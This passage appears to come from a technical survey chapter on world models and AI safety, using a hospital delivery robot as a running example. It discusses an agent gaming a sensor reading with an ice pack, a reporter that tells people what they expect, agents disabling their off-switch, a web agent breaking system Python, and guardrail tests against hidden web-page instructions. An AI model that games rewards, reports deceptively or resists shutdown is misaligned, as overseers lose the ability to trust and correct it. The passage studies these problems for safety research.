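| | Robot | Lift door | Load | Lobby lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, run 1 | lobby | open | sample | on |
| After, run 1 | lift | open | sample | on |
| Before, run 2 | lobby | open | none | on |
| After, run 2 | lift | open | none | on |

The load differed between the runs, so it can't be a precondition. The lights were on both times, so the learned model includes that as a precondition. The robot therefore won't take the lift in the dark until it has a record of somebody doing so.

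Requiring the lights to be on keeps the forecast correct, even though it looks silly. Entering the lift might trigger a motion sensor that switches the lights on, and these records couldn't show this because the lights were already on. Since the model applies only when they are on, its forecast is right whether or not there is such a sensor. Stern and Juba prove in general that whenever the learned model allows an action, the action is possible and leads to exactly the predicted state, so every plan made with the model works.

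The price is that the planner may find no plan where one exists. With no records it can do nothing at all. Stern and Juba calculate how many recorded runs are enough to keep this rare:

m ≥ (2 ln d) × |A| / ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

|A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe the state, and d the most values any variable can take. With probability 1 − δ, the planner then fails on at most a share ε of solvable problems. For 20 actions, 10 variables with up to four values, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the answer is about 10,900 runs, or 55 days of the robot's trips. New problems have to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

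Later papers extend the idea to richer descriptions. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) learns one general rule for an action such as loading any item onto any trolley, assuming that different slots in the rule always refer to different objects. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers actions whose effects depend on the situation. Numeric conditions are harder to learn. A robot might need its load to be no heavier than a ramp can bear, but *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) proves that no safe learner can learn a comparison such as x ≤ y from successes alone. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) keeps every model that fits the records and extracts two from them, a cautious one whose plans always work and a permissive one that never rules out a workable plan. An engineer can use the differences between these two to choose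 which demonstration to collect next.

The safety proof assumes that actions have fixed results and that the records show the whole state. Neither assumption holds for the ward. If the variables leave out whether the ward is busy, and the records include only successful entries, the learned model will predict that entering always works. So the guarantee is most useful in settings like warehouses and software, where engineers can come closer to listing everything that matters.

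### Simulating a web action before taking it

A web page offers too many different actions for anyone to write all their preconditions and effects, and many of them, such as placing an order, are hard to undo. But a language model has read a great deal about websites and can often describe what a click will do. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent on this, called WebDreamer. At each step it goes through the following routine:

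1. A language model proposes several actions and drops those that are clearly irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, a model writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. A model scores each forecast as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several such scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the best average, looks at the real page and starts again.

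The researchers compared this with a reactive agent and with tree search, which tries actions on the real site and backtracks. Tree search was possible only in VisualWebArena, a set of copied websites that can be reset. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
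| Tree search | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o forecasts | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B forecasts | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B forecasts | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the GPT-4o result in VisualWebArena as 23.2%. Dreamer-7B is the small Qwen model after further training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, and that training closed most of its gap with GPT-4o. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks, so it could be luck, but all three benchmarks showed gains. WebDreamer took about three minutes per shopping task, compared with 13 for tree search and one and a half for the reactive agent.

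The forecasts themselves seem to matter, because most of the gain disappeared when Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the model score the candidate actions directly. Forecasting one step ahead gave the best results. With two or three steps, the advantage over the reactive agent shrank because the model generated convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, and after a few such steps every option looked promising.

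Later systems change what the forecast contains. R-WoM, which *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes among WebDreamer's successors, looks up documents to correct the language model's wrong or outdated knowledge. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts how a desktop program's window will change. Its agents gained more from knowing that a menu would open than from an exact picture of the menu, and they beat agents that used a better image generator. The simulations also helped them avoid repeating an action that leads back to the same screen.

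### Agents that ignore a good forecast

WebDreamer's program runs and compares simulations without giving the agent a choice. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to simulate. They gave nine models that handle text and images optional access to a simulator in four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling into a hole, finding a place, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes to their targets. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were never wrong.

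| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

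Perfect forecasts lowered the success of six of the nine models. Instructing the models to simulate before every action made results even worse. Some kept simulating and replanning without acting. Others simulated only the action they already favoured and took a plausible result as confirmation. Tasks with more simulator calls had lower success rates, but this may partly be because the models called the simulator more often on harder tasks.

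Che and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and action in their trained agents. At 710 fixed points in the household tasks, the agent trained on true outcomes preferred the real next observation to a false one far more strongly than the agent trained on mismatched outcomes did. But after reasoning, the two agents chose much the same actions.

Newer models may make better use of a simulator, since all the models Qian and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 gained on the grid, from 77% to 89%. Until someone shows that they do, it seems safer to copy WebDreamer, where the program fixes when to simulate, simulates several different actions and compares the results. Qian and colleagues suggest something similar, in which the agent simulates several rival guesses instead of checking one.

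### Forecasts that block an action

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, separates simulators, which help an agent choose among actions, from verifiers, which check an action it has already proposed. Verifiers matter most for safety. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies one to phone apps, screening the user's instruction and then the predicted consequences of each tap.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) begin *SafePred* with a case they observed. An agent needed a newer version of Python for a project, so it changed the version that the operating system relied on. The change looked like an ordinary upgrade, but it broke other software so badly that fixing it could require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that judges an action only by the current screen would probably allow this change.

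SafePred gives a language model the screen, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps and a list of safety rules. The model describes the immediate change on the screen and the likely long-term effect on the task, then names any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its action and plan. SafePred doesn't simulate a chain of future screens, because Chen and colleagues consider such chains unreliable when a website can change or an attacker can interfere.

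SafePred was tested with a GPT-4o agent on OS-Harm, which covers desktop programs, and on WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail, gives feedback without forecasting.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: obeyed rules | OS-Harm: finished task | WASP: obeyed rules | WASP: finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
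| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These are large improvements over no guardrail, but it's unclear how much comes from forecasting. SafePred also rewrites the agent's plan, which could explain much of the rise in finished tasks. When the researchers asked each guardrail only to label single steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, close to HarmonyGuard's 89.5%. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, where forecasts ought to help most, the agent without a guardrail already obeyed the rules 93.2% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. A control like the one in Che and colleagues' audit, with forecasts taken from unrelated steps, would show how much the forecasts contribute.

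A verifier of this kind also depends on its list of rules. If no rule covers the system's own Python, even a correct forecast may not stop the agent.

### Side effects that nobody listed

A side effect is a change that an action causes and that its objective neither asks for nor counts. Nobody can list them all, so some researchers have looked for a general penalty on disruption. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

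R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still collect by pursuing auxiliary goal i from then on. The absolute value bars make the penalty count gains as well as losses. The lower sum puts the penalty on a fixed scale, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a trolley is in the robot's way. The robot can go round, or save time by pushing the trolley into an alcove, where it will jam. The hospital's reward doesn't mention trolleys. With three auxiliary goals and λ = 0.6, the sums are as follows:

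| | Do nothing | Go round | Push the trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Still attainable: get to the laundry | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Still attainable: open the alcove cupboard | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Still attainable: return the trolley to its bay | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total change | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Reward after penalty | 0 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The robot goes round, though it has no explicit goal of avoiding jammed trolleys. With λ = 0.2 it would push, since the reward would be 0.90 for pushing and 0.79 for going round.

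The auxiliary goals can be random. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect, because a jammed crate makes most goals that involve the crate or the space around it harder to achieve. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later found that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger worlds.

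Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counts situations instead of goals. It takes every possible state, measures how much harder the agent's action has made it to reach, and averages the losses:

d = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1. If there are 100 possible states and the trolley is outside the alcove in 40 of them, the penalty for pushing it in is 0.40. There is no penalty for going round if the robot can always come back and the measure ignores travel time. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so the penalty for breaking one vase was the same as for breaking a hundred.

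Relative reachability penalises losses but ignores gains, so it doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, which lets the agent do more than it could after a shutdown. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a similar reason for penalising both gains and losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising both also discourages the agent from making changes that people would welcome.

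### The baseline and delayed effects

Both measures compare the result of an action with a baseline, and a poor baseline can itself cause bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with conveyor belts. When the baseline was the starting state, their agent took a dish of sushi off the belt to stop a customer eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was how the world would be if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

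The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so eating sushi brings no penalty and the agent is penalized only once for moving the vase. Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small worlds, where the agent had to avoid jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

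| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, without looking ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
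| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The table doesn't show that attainable utility is a better measure than relative reachability, because the version of relative reachability tested there used a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with their choices on those two points. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, both measures handled the sushi, the vase and a box correctly with the stepwise baseline.

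The version without looking ahead failed because of a delayed effect. The agent shuts down unless it disables its switch within two steps. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step that the agent stays on, with a discount of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though the agent is really choosing between staying on and shutting down. The remedy is to use a world model to forecast several steps of doing nothing after each option, so that the comparison includes the shutdown.

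The stepwise baseline can still fail when the agent looks ahead. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) considers tasks that require an action with a delayed side effect. Suppose a robot has to open a fridge to collect a sample, and the medicines inside will spoil if the door stays open. Once the robot has opened the door, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close it. The paper recommends comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start. The door is shut in that world, so the robot has a reason to shut it, but this is the same baseline that led an agent to put the vase back on the belt. Closing the fridge and returning the vase both restore what would have happened without the agent, so no choice of baseline can capture people's preference for the first over the second.

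"Doing nothing" is also a poor standard when it is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Letting go of the wheel would end in a crash, so an agent judged against that outcome would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

All of these penalties depend on accurate forecasts. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of their small worlds, and Turner and colleagues' planning agents also had one. The hospital robot would have to use its learned model. If the encoder has discarded information about the oxygen tube on the floor, the penalty won't detect any change when the robot rolls over the tube.

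### What the sensors will show and what will be true

Even an accurate forecast may be about the wrong thing. A world model learns from sensor readings, so it predicts readings, while the hospital cares about facts such as whether a blood sample is still cold. The readings are usually a good guide to those facts, but the robot's own actions can make them misleading.

Suppose the robot carries blood in a cool box with a thermometer, and gets its reward if the thermometer reads 4 °C on arrival. It is considering two plans:

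| Plan | Chance of a good reading | Chance that the blood is cold |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short, cool route | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Take the long route with an ice pack against the thermometer | 0.99 | 0.60 |

A planner that goes by the reading chooses the ice pack. The model's forecasts are correct, and a test against later thermometer readings would find nothing wrong with them. (The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to come across one like this.)

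Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge its plans by the predicted view from a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted view would look fine, but the model might well contain the information that the diamond is gone, because it has to track what is in the room to predict the view correctly.

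The obvious solution is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the blood cold?" from the world model's latent state. Staff supply the correct answers for a few thousand past deliveries. However, a reporter that predicts what staff would conclude from the thermometer would fit those answers as well as one that translates what the latent state contains about the blood. The two reporters agree on every delivery for which the staff's answer was right, but they differ in the ice-pack case, where the one that predicts the staff's conclusion answers that the blood is cold.

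The report considers many ways to favour the honest translator and looks for a case where each would fail. For example, training could penalise complicated reporters. But the world model may represent blood and ice packs in a way that is hard to translate into human terms, and then a network that roughly imitates what staff would conclude could be simpler than the honest translator. No method in the report survived all the counterexamples.

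The hospital case is easier to solve because the laboratory can measure the blood with its own thermometer. If it does so for a random sample of deliveries, including some where the robot tried unusual plans, the ice-pack trick shows up as a good reading with warm blood, and engineers can train on the laboratory's results. The problem is hard when people have no such measurement, or when the agent's plans can also affect the laboratory's thermometer.

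## Choosing actions without exploiting the model's mistakes

A robot that plans with a world model may compare hundreds of plans before it moves. If the model overestimates how well a few of them will work, the robot is most likely to choose one of those. Engineers can correct for this when they score the plans, or check the chosen action before the robot carries it out.

### Planning step by step

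The standard way to plan with a world model is model-predictive control, which repeats five steps:

1. Propose a set of action sequences, such as "go on for three seconds, then slow down for two".
2. Run each sequence through the world model to get a rollout.
3. Add up the predicted rewards in each rollout, often with a value estimate for whatever follows the last step.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
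5. Take a new observation and start again.

The robot discards the rest of the chosen sequence because the new observation gives it a better starting point. If a porter steps out after one second, the robot takes him into account in its next plan. The proposed sequences can be random, but many planners improve them over several rounds by keeping the best ones and drawing new ones close to those.

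The alternative is to train a policy on imagined rollouts, as Dreamer does. The policy reacts quickly because it doesn't have to search. But Wang and colleagues point out in their safety survey that it can keep the biases it learned from the model even if it never uses the model again. Suppose the hospital robot's model underestimates how far the robot slides on a wet floor. Once engineers correct the model, a robot that plans with it drives more carefully on its next trip, but a robot using a policy trained in the old model keeps driving too fast until they retrain the policy.

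### Why search finds errors

Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the planner picks the plan with the highest score, that score is on average about 2.5 too high. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 plans and about 3.2 with 1,000.

This does no harm when the plans are equally good, because the result is only worse than predicted, but it can lead the robot to choose a worse plan when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. For example, suppose the robot has ten familiar routes, each worth −2, whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. It also has ten unfamiliar routes, each worth −4, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. On average, the highest score is −1.7 among the familiar routes and −0.9 among the unfamiliar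 ones. The robot picks an unfamiliar route about three times in four, although each one is twice as bad as a familiar route.

Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models using preferences, describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and using them to earn returns that don't carry over to the real environment. In one task in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a robot had to swing a ball into a cup, and the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup.

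A more accurate model makes the problem smaller but rarely removes it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second actually does better. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, any model that rates some better and worse policies as equal also ranks some pair the wrong way round, unless it rates every policy the same. This holds even among policies that are all close to the best. Choosing from a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either, and the paper doesn't establish when it would.

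### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

If the planner favours plans that the model knows little about, an obvious remedy is to mark those plans down:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u estimates how uncertain the model is about the result, and λ sets the weight on u. This uncertainty penalty has the same form as the side-effect penalties, which are based on how much disruption an action causes.

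*MOPO* (2020) made this approach well known for offline learning, where engineers have a fixed set of recordings and can't run new trials. The method trains an ensemble on the recordings, generates short rollouts with penalised rewards, and trains a policy on those rollouts.

The choice of u matters. In the earlier example, the standard deviation across the five networks' forecasts of the robot's rolling distance was 0.6 cm on the dry floor and 10.5 cm on the freshly mopped floor. But the standard deviation each network predicted for its own forecast was 2 cm on both floors. Suppose the predicted reward is −3 for a shortcut over the wet floor and −6 for the dry route.

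| Penalty | Dry route | Wet shortcut | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.0 | −3.0 | Wet |
| Disagreement between networks, λ = 0.1 | −6.1 | −4.1 | Wet |
| Disagreement between networks, λ = 0.5 | −6.3 | −8.3 | Dry |
| Largest spread that any one network predicts, λ = 0.5 | −7.0 | −4.0 | Wet |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in these methods as typically based on disagreement. But *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the 2020 work tried only the measure in the last row, and that others introduced the alternatives later. In this example, the original measure gives both floors the same penalty, so it doesn't affect the choice.

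A theorem for MOPO shows that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where u is small, provided that u is, up to a constant, never smaller than the model's true error. This condition can't be checked directly because computing the true error would require knowing the real dynamics, as *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. In practice, engineers use an estimate, which may be too low.

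MOReL, also from 2020, applies the same idea by ending a simulated run at any transition whose uncertainty exceeds a limit, so that a plan can't collect reward beyond that point. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO to a different training algorithm in order to train policies for real robots.

All of these methods make the agent avoid what it doesn't know, even when it is harmless. A robot that never drives on wet floors never collects the data that would show how to do it safely. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the agent avoid uncertain regions in imagined rollouts but seek out promising uncertain regions when it acts for real, so that the model improves there. A hospital robot would have to do this exploration at night in an empty corridor.

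### Short rollouts and familiar data

Engineers can also limit how far ahead the robot plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out how far is safe. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Then no two policies can differ by more than ε in the real world and by more than ε the other way in the model, as long as the horizon is at most

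H = ( (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2

The horizon here is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where the discount γ is how much each step's reward counts relative to the one before. A discount of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps.

The hospital's rewards range from −50 to 0, so ε = 0.02 corresponds to one point, the penalty for waiting one second, and ε = 1 corresponds to 50 points, the penalty for one close encounter.

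| Largest reversal to tolerate | Safe horizon, δ = 0.01 | Safe horizon, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 steps | 15 steps |
| 50 points | 11 steps | 101 steps |

Planning ten times as far requires a model roughly a hundred times as accurate. These are worst-case figures for a finite world that the agent observes completely, and a particular model may be safe to use for much longer plans. Even so, a 1% error leaves little safety margin when the robot weighs a second's delay against a collision.

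*Dream-MPC* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from practice. On one simulated task, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, the model's predicted returns were close to those the agent then got, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that this is probably because the planning horizon was short and the agent replanned at every step. This is only one task, though, and new observations in it soon reveal a mistake.

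A short horizon also leaves out later consequences. If the robot plans only five seconds ahead, it will enter a narrow corridor even though a patient's bed will arrive in twenty seconds. A value estimate at the end of the rollout can make up for this, but the estimate is also learned, so a planner can exploit its errors in the same way.

The other option is to keep the agent close to behaviour that the recordings cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the more a policy departs from the recorded one, the more it reaches states outside the data, where the model is more likely to be wrong. When engineers have no uncertainty estimate, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) suggests modelling the distribution of the world model's training data and restricting the search to the region it covers. However, the robot then can't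 improve much on whoever made the recordings. If real trials are possible, the same paper recommends collecting data wherever the model turned out to be wrong and retraining the model, although in a corridor the robot would have to make each mistake at least once.

### Checking actions against a written rule

The remedies described so far change how the robot scores its plans. A safety filter instead checks the action the planner proposes, without changing the planner. The simplest kind is a shield, which compares the action with a hand-written rule.

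Suppose the robot must stop at least half a metre short of any obstacle. It drives at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and brakes at 1 m/s². It covers 0.2 m before the brakes act and 0.5 m while braking, so the shield has to trigger the brakes when an obstacle is 1.2 m away. If the shield waited until the obstacle was half a metre away, the robot would hit it.

This check uses the laser scanner and a braking formula, not the learned world model. If the model fails to track a porter, the shield still stops the robot once the scanner detects him. But the braking formula is itself a small model of the world, and it is wrong on a wet floor. Someone also has to write the rule in terms that the sensors can measure, which is easy for distance but hard for "don't spill the samples".

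### Asking whether failure is still avoidable

For hazards like spilling, engineers can train a classifier on images that people have labelled as safe or failed. The classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has happened. That alone is too late to be useful, so the filter needs to know whether the robot can still avoid a failure. Reachability analysis answers this with a value V:

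V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state the world model predicts after action a. V is the lowest margin the robot will meet from now on if it always takes the safest action, so a negative V means the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose the robot carries a rack of sample tubes, and the classifier gives an upright rack a margin of 1, a leaning one 0.4 and a fallen one −1. A leaning rack has the same margin whether the robot is moving slowly or fast, but V also depends on whether the robot can still keep the rack from falling. If the robot is moving slowly, gentle braking will set the rack upright, so V = min(0.4, 1) = 0.4. If it is moving fast, the rack will fall whether the robot brakes or not, so V = min(0.4, −1) = −1.

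V takes the lowest margin along the way instead of adding up rewards, so a fast delivery can't make up for a fallen rack. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to. If V for that state is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a second policy, trained to keep V as high as possible, takes over.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned V by reinforcement learning inside a world model. In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recording, V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged a failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and the arm finished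 the task in all the other runs. An older method, which estimates the risk of a violation, reduced the share to 22%, but only with a threshold so strict that 70% of runs never finished.

They then had a real arm pick up an open bag of sweets. The training data were 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 runs that ended in spills. A policy that had learned a bad way to grip the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet spilled. A good policy did equally well with and without the filter.

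The same filter worked on bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed on two of the three bags from another brand, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but the transition network had never learned how they move. Their filter also needs a new V for every new hazard. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this with a filter that can be given a picture of what to avoid while the robot is running. A hospital could show it a picture of an oxygen tube, for example, provided the latent state retains information about tubes.

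### When the model is confidently wrong

A safety filter trained inside a world model inherits the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives towards an obstacle, and the model's training data doesn't show the car entering it. In the model's imagined rollout, the car jumps to a safe place on the far side, so the filter does not detect the danger.

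To fix this, they count high uncertainty as a failure. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and if its members disagree by more than a conformal threshold, the margin becomes negative even if nothing is visibly wrong. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, using 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
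|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter that also avoids uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter replaces five times as many actions to achieve this improvement, and one failure in five remains. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast can be wrong even where the data are plentiful and the networks agree.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) deliberately created that situation. They trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the filter that relies on it let the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, which checks whether its value estimates are consistent with one another, also let the car crash, because those estimates all came from the same wrong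 model. An uncertainty penalty would fail too, since it subtracts almost nothing when the networks agree.

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses a measurement instead. At every step it compares the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the new observation. It then looks for the lowest V within a certain distance of the next prediction:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

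Here ẑ is the predicted state, and the radius q grows when recent errors have been large. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and V is 0.5 at the predicted state but 0.1 somewhere within the radius, the filter intervenes. In the slippery zone, the error rose immediately and the filter steered away in time.

They also tested four filters on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each filter, they replayed 20 recordings that had ended in failure and 20 that had succeeded, under each of three conditions. In normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failures. When the tomato was jerked out suddenly, only Cao and Bansal's filter and the one that avoids uncertainty rescued many. When the camera images arrived late, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many as the best of the other three. The search for the lowest V raised the computing time from about 18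 to 40 milliseconds a step, which is fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

This filter can react only after the model makes an error. It starts cautiously, with the radius at its maximum, but a robot that has driven for ten minutes without surprises will rely fully on its model when it meets its first oxygen tube. An attacker may also cause prediction errors deliberately by corrupting a model's data or inputs, as Wang and colleagues' safety survey notes.

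### Filters that refuse too much

A filter's failure rate means little unless we also know how many safe actions it refuses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured both in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*.

In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze that contains a randomly placed block, which is visible in the camera images. The planner compares 300 sequences of five actions, and the filter brakes the ball when it classifies an action as unsafe. They built three versions of the filter: one on the latent state that the planner already uses, one on a latent state also trained to predict safety labels, and one on a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

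Each filter had a conformal threshold that should let through at most 2% of unsafe actions. (The anomaly detectors used such a threshold to bound false alarms. Here the researchers had recordings of unsafe actions, so they could bound misses instead.)

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions let through, block only | Goals reached | Runs ending against a wall | Runs ending against the block |
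|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state also trained on safety | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

All three filters let through about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as intended. But the first two let through 15% and 12% of the unsafe actions that involved the block. Their overall rates stayed near 2% because they caught nearly all the others, so checking only the guarantee would not have revealed the problem.

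The cause is the same as with the oxygen tube. The planner's latent state had left out the block. When Mootz and colleagues moved only the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other, the first filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. A filter that can't distinguish the scenes can avoid the unsafe push only by refusing the safe one too, so it refuses more actions. Mootz and colleagues prove more generally that if a filter makes one decision for each group of similar latent states and actions, and must catch every recorded hazard, it has to refuse every safe action that shares a group with a hazard. On the planner's latent state, at the resolution they chose, that would be about 96% of all safe actions, compared with about 45% with the separate encoder.

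More of the separate encoder's runs ended against a wall, so it isn't better on every count. The results also come from one maze and one world model. A more basic limitation is that the 2% bound covers only random actions like those in the recordings, whereas a planner searches for actions that score well. If it can try again after each refusal, it may find actions that the filter wrongly accepts, just as it finds errors in the world model.

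### Proofs about a world model

None of these filters guarantees that the whole system is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using three parts to provide such a guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct.

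For the hospital robot, the specification might be that the chance of hitting a person at more than walking pace stays below one in a million per trip. A very capable AI system could write the policy and the proof. Nobody would have to trust that system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a small, well-tested program can do the checking.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the required world model, though they don't dispute the logic. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies only to a model, never to the physical world, and that the settings where people most want guarantees are too complex to model and measure well enough. The exploitation results add to this worry, because a system searching for a policy with a safety proof may find one whose proof holds only because the model is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues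 describe a similar limit of their own method, which at best ensures that the robot will do all it can to avoid failure in its representation of the world.

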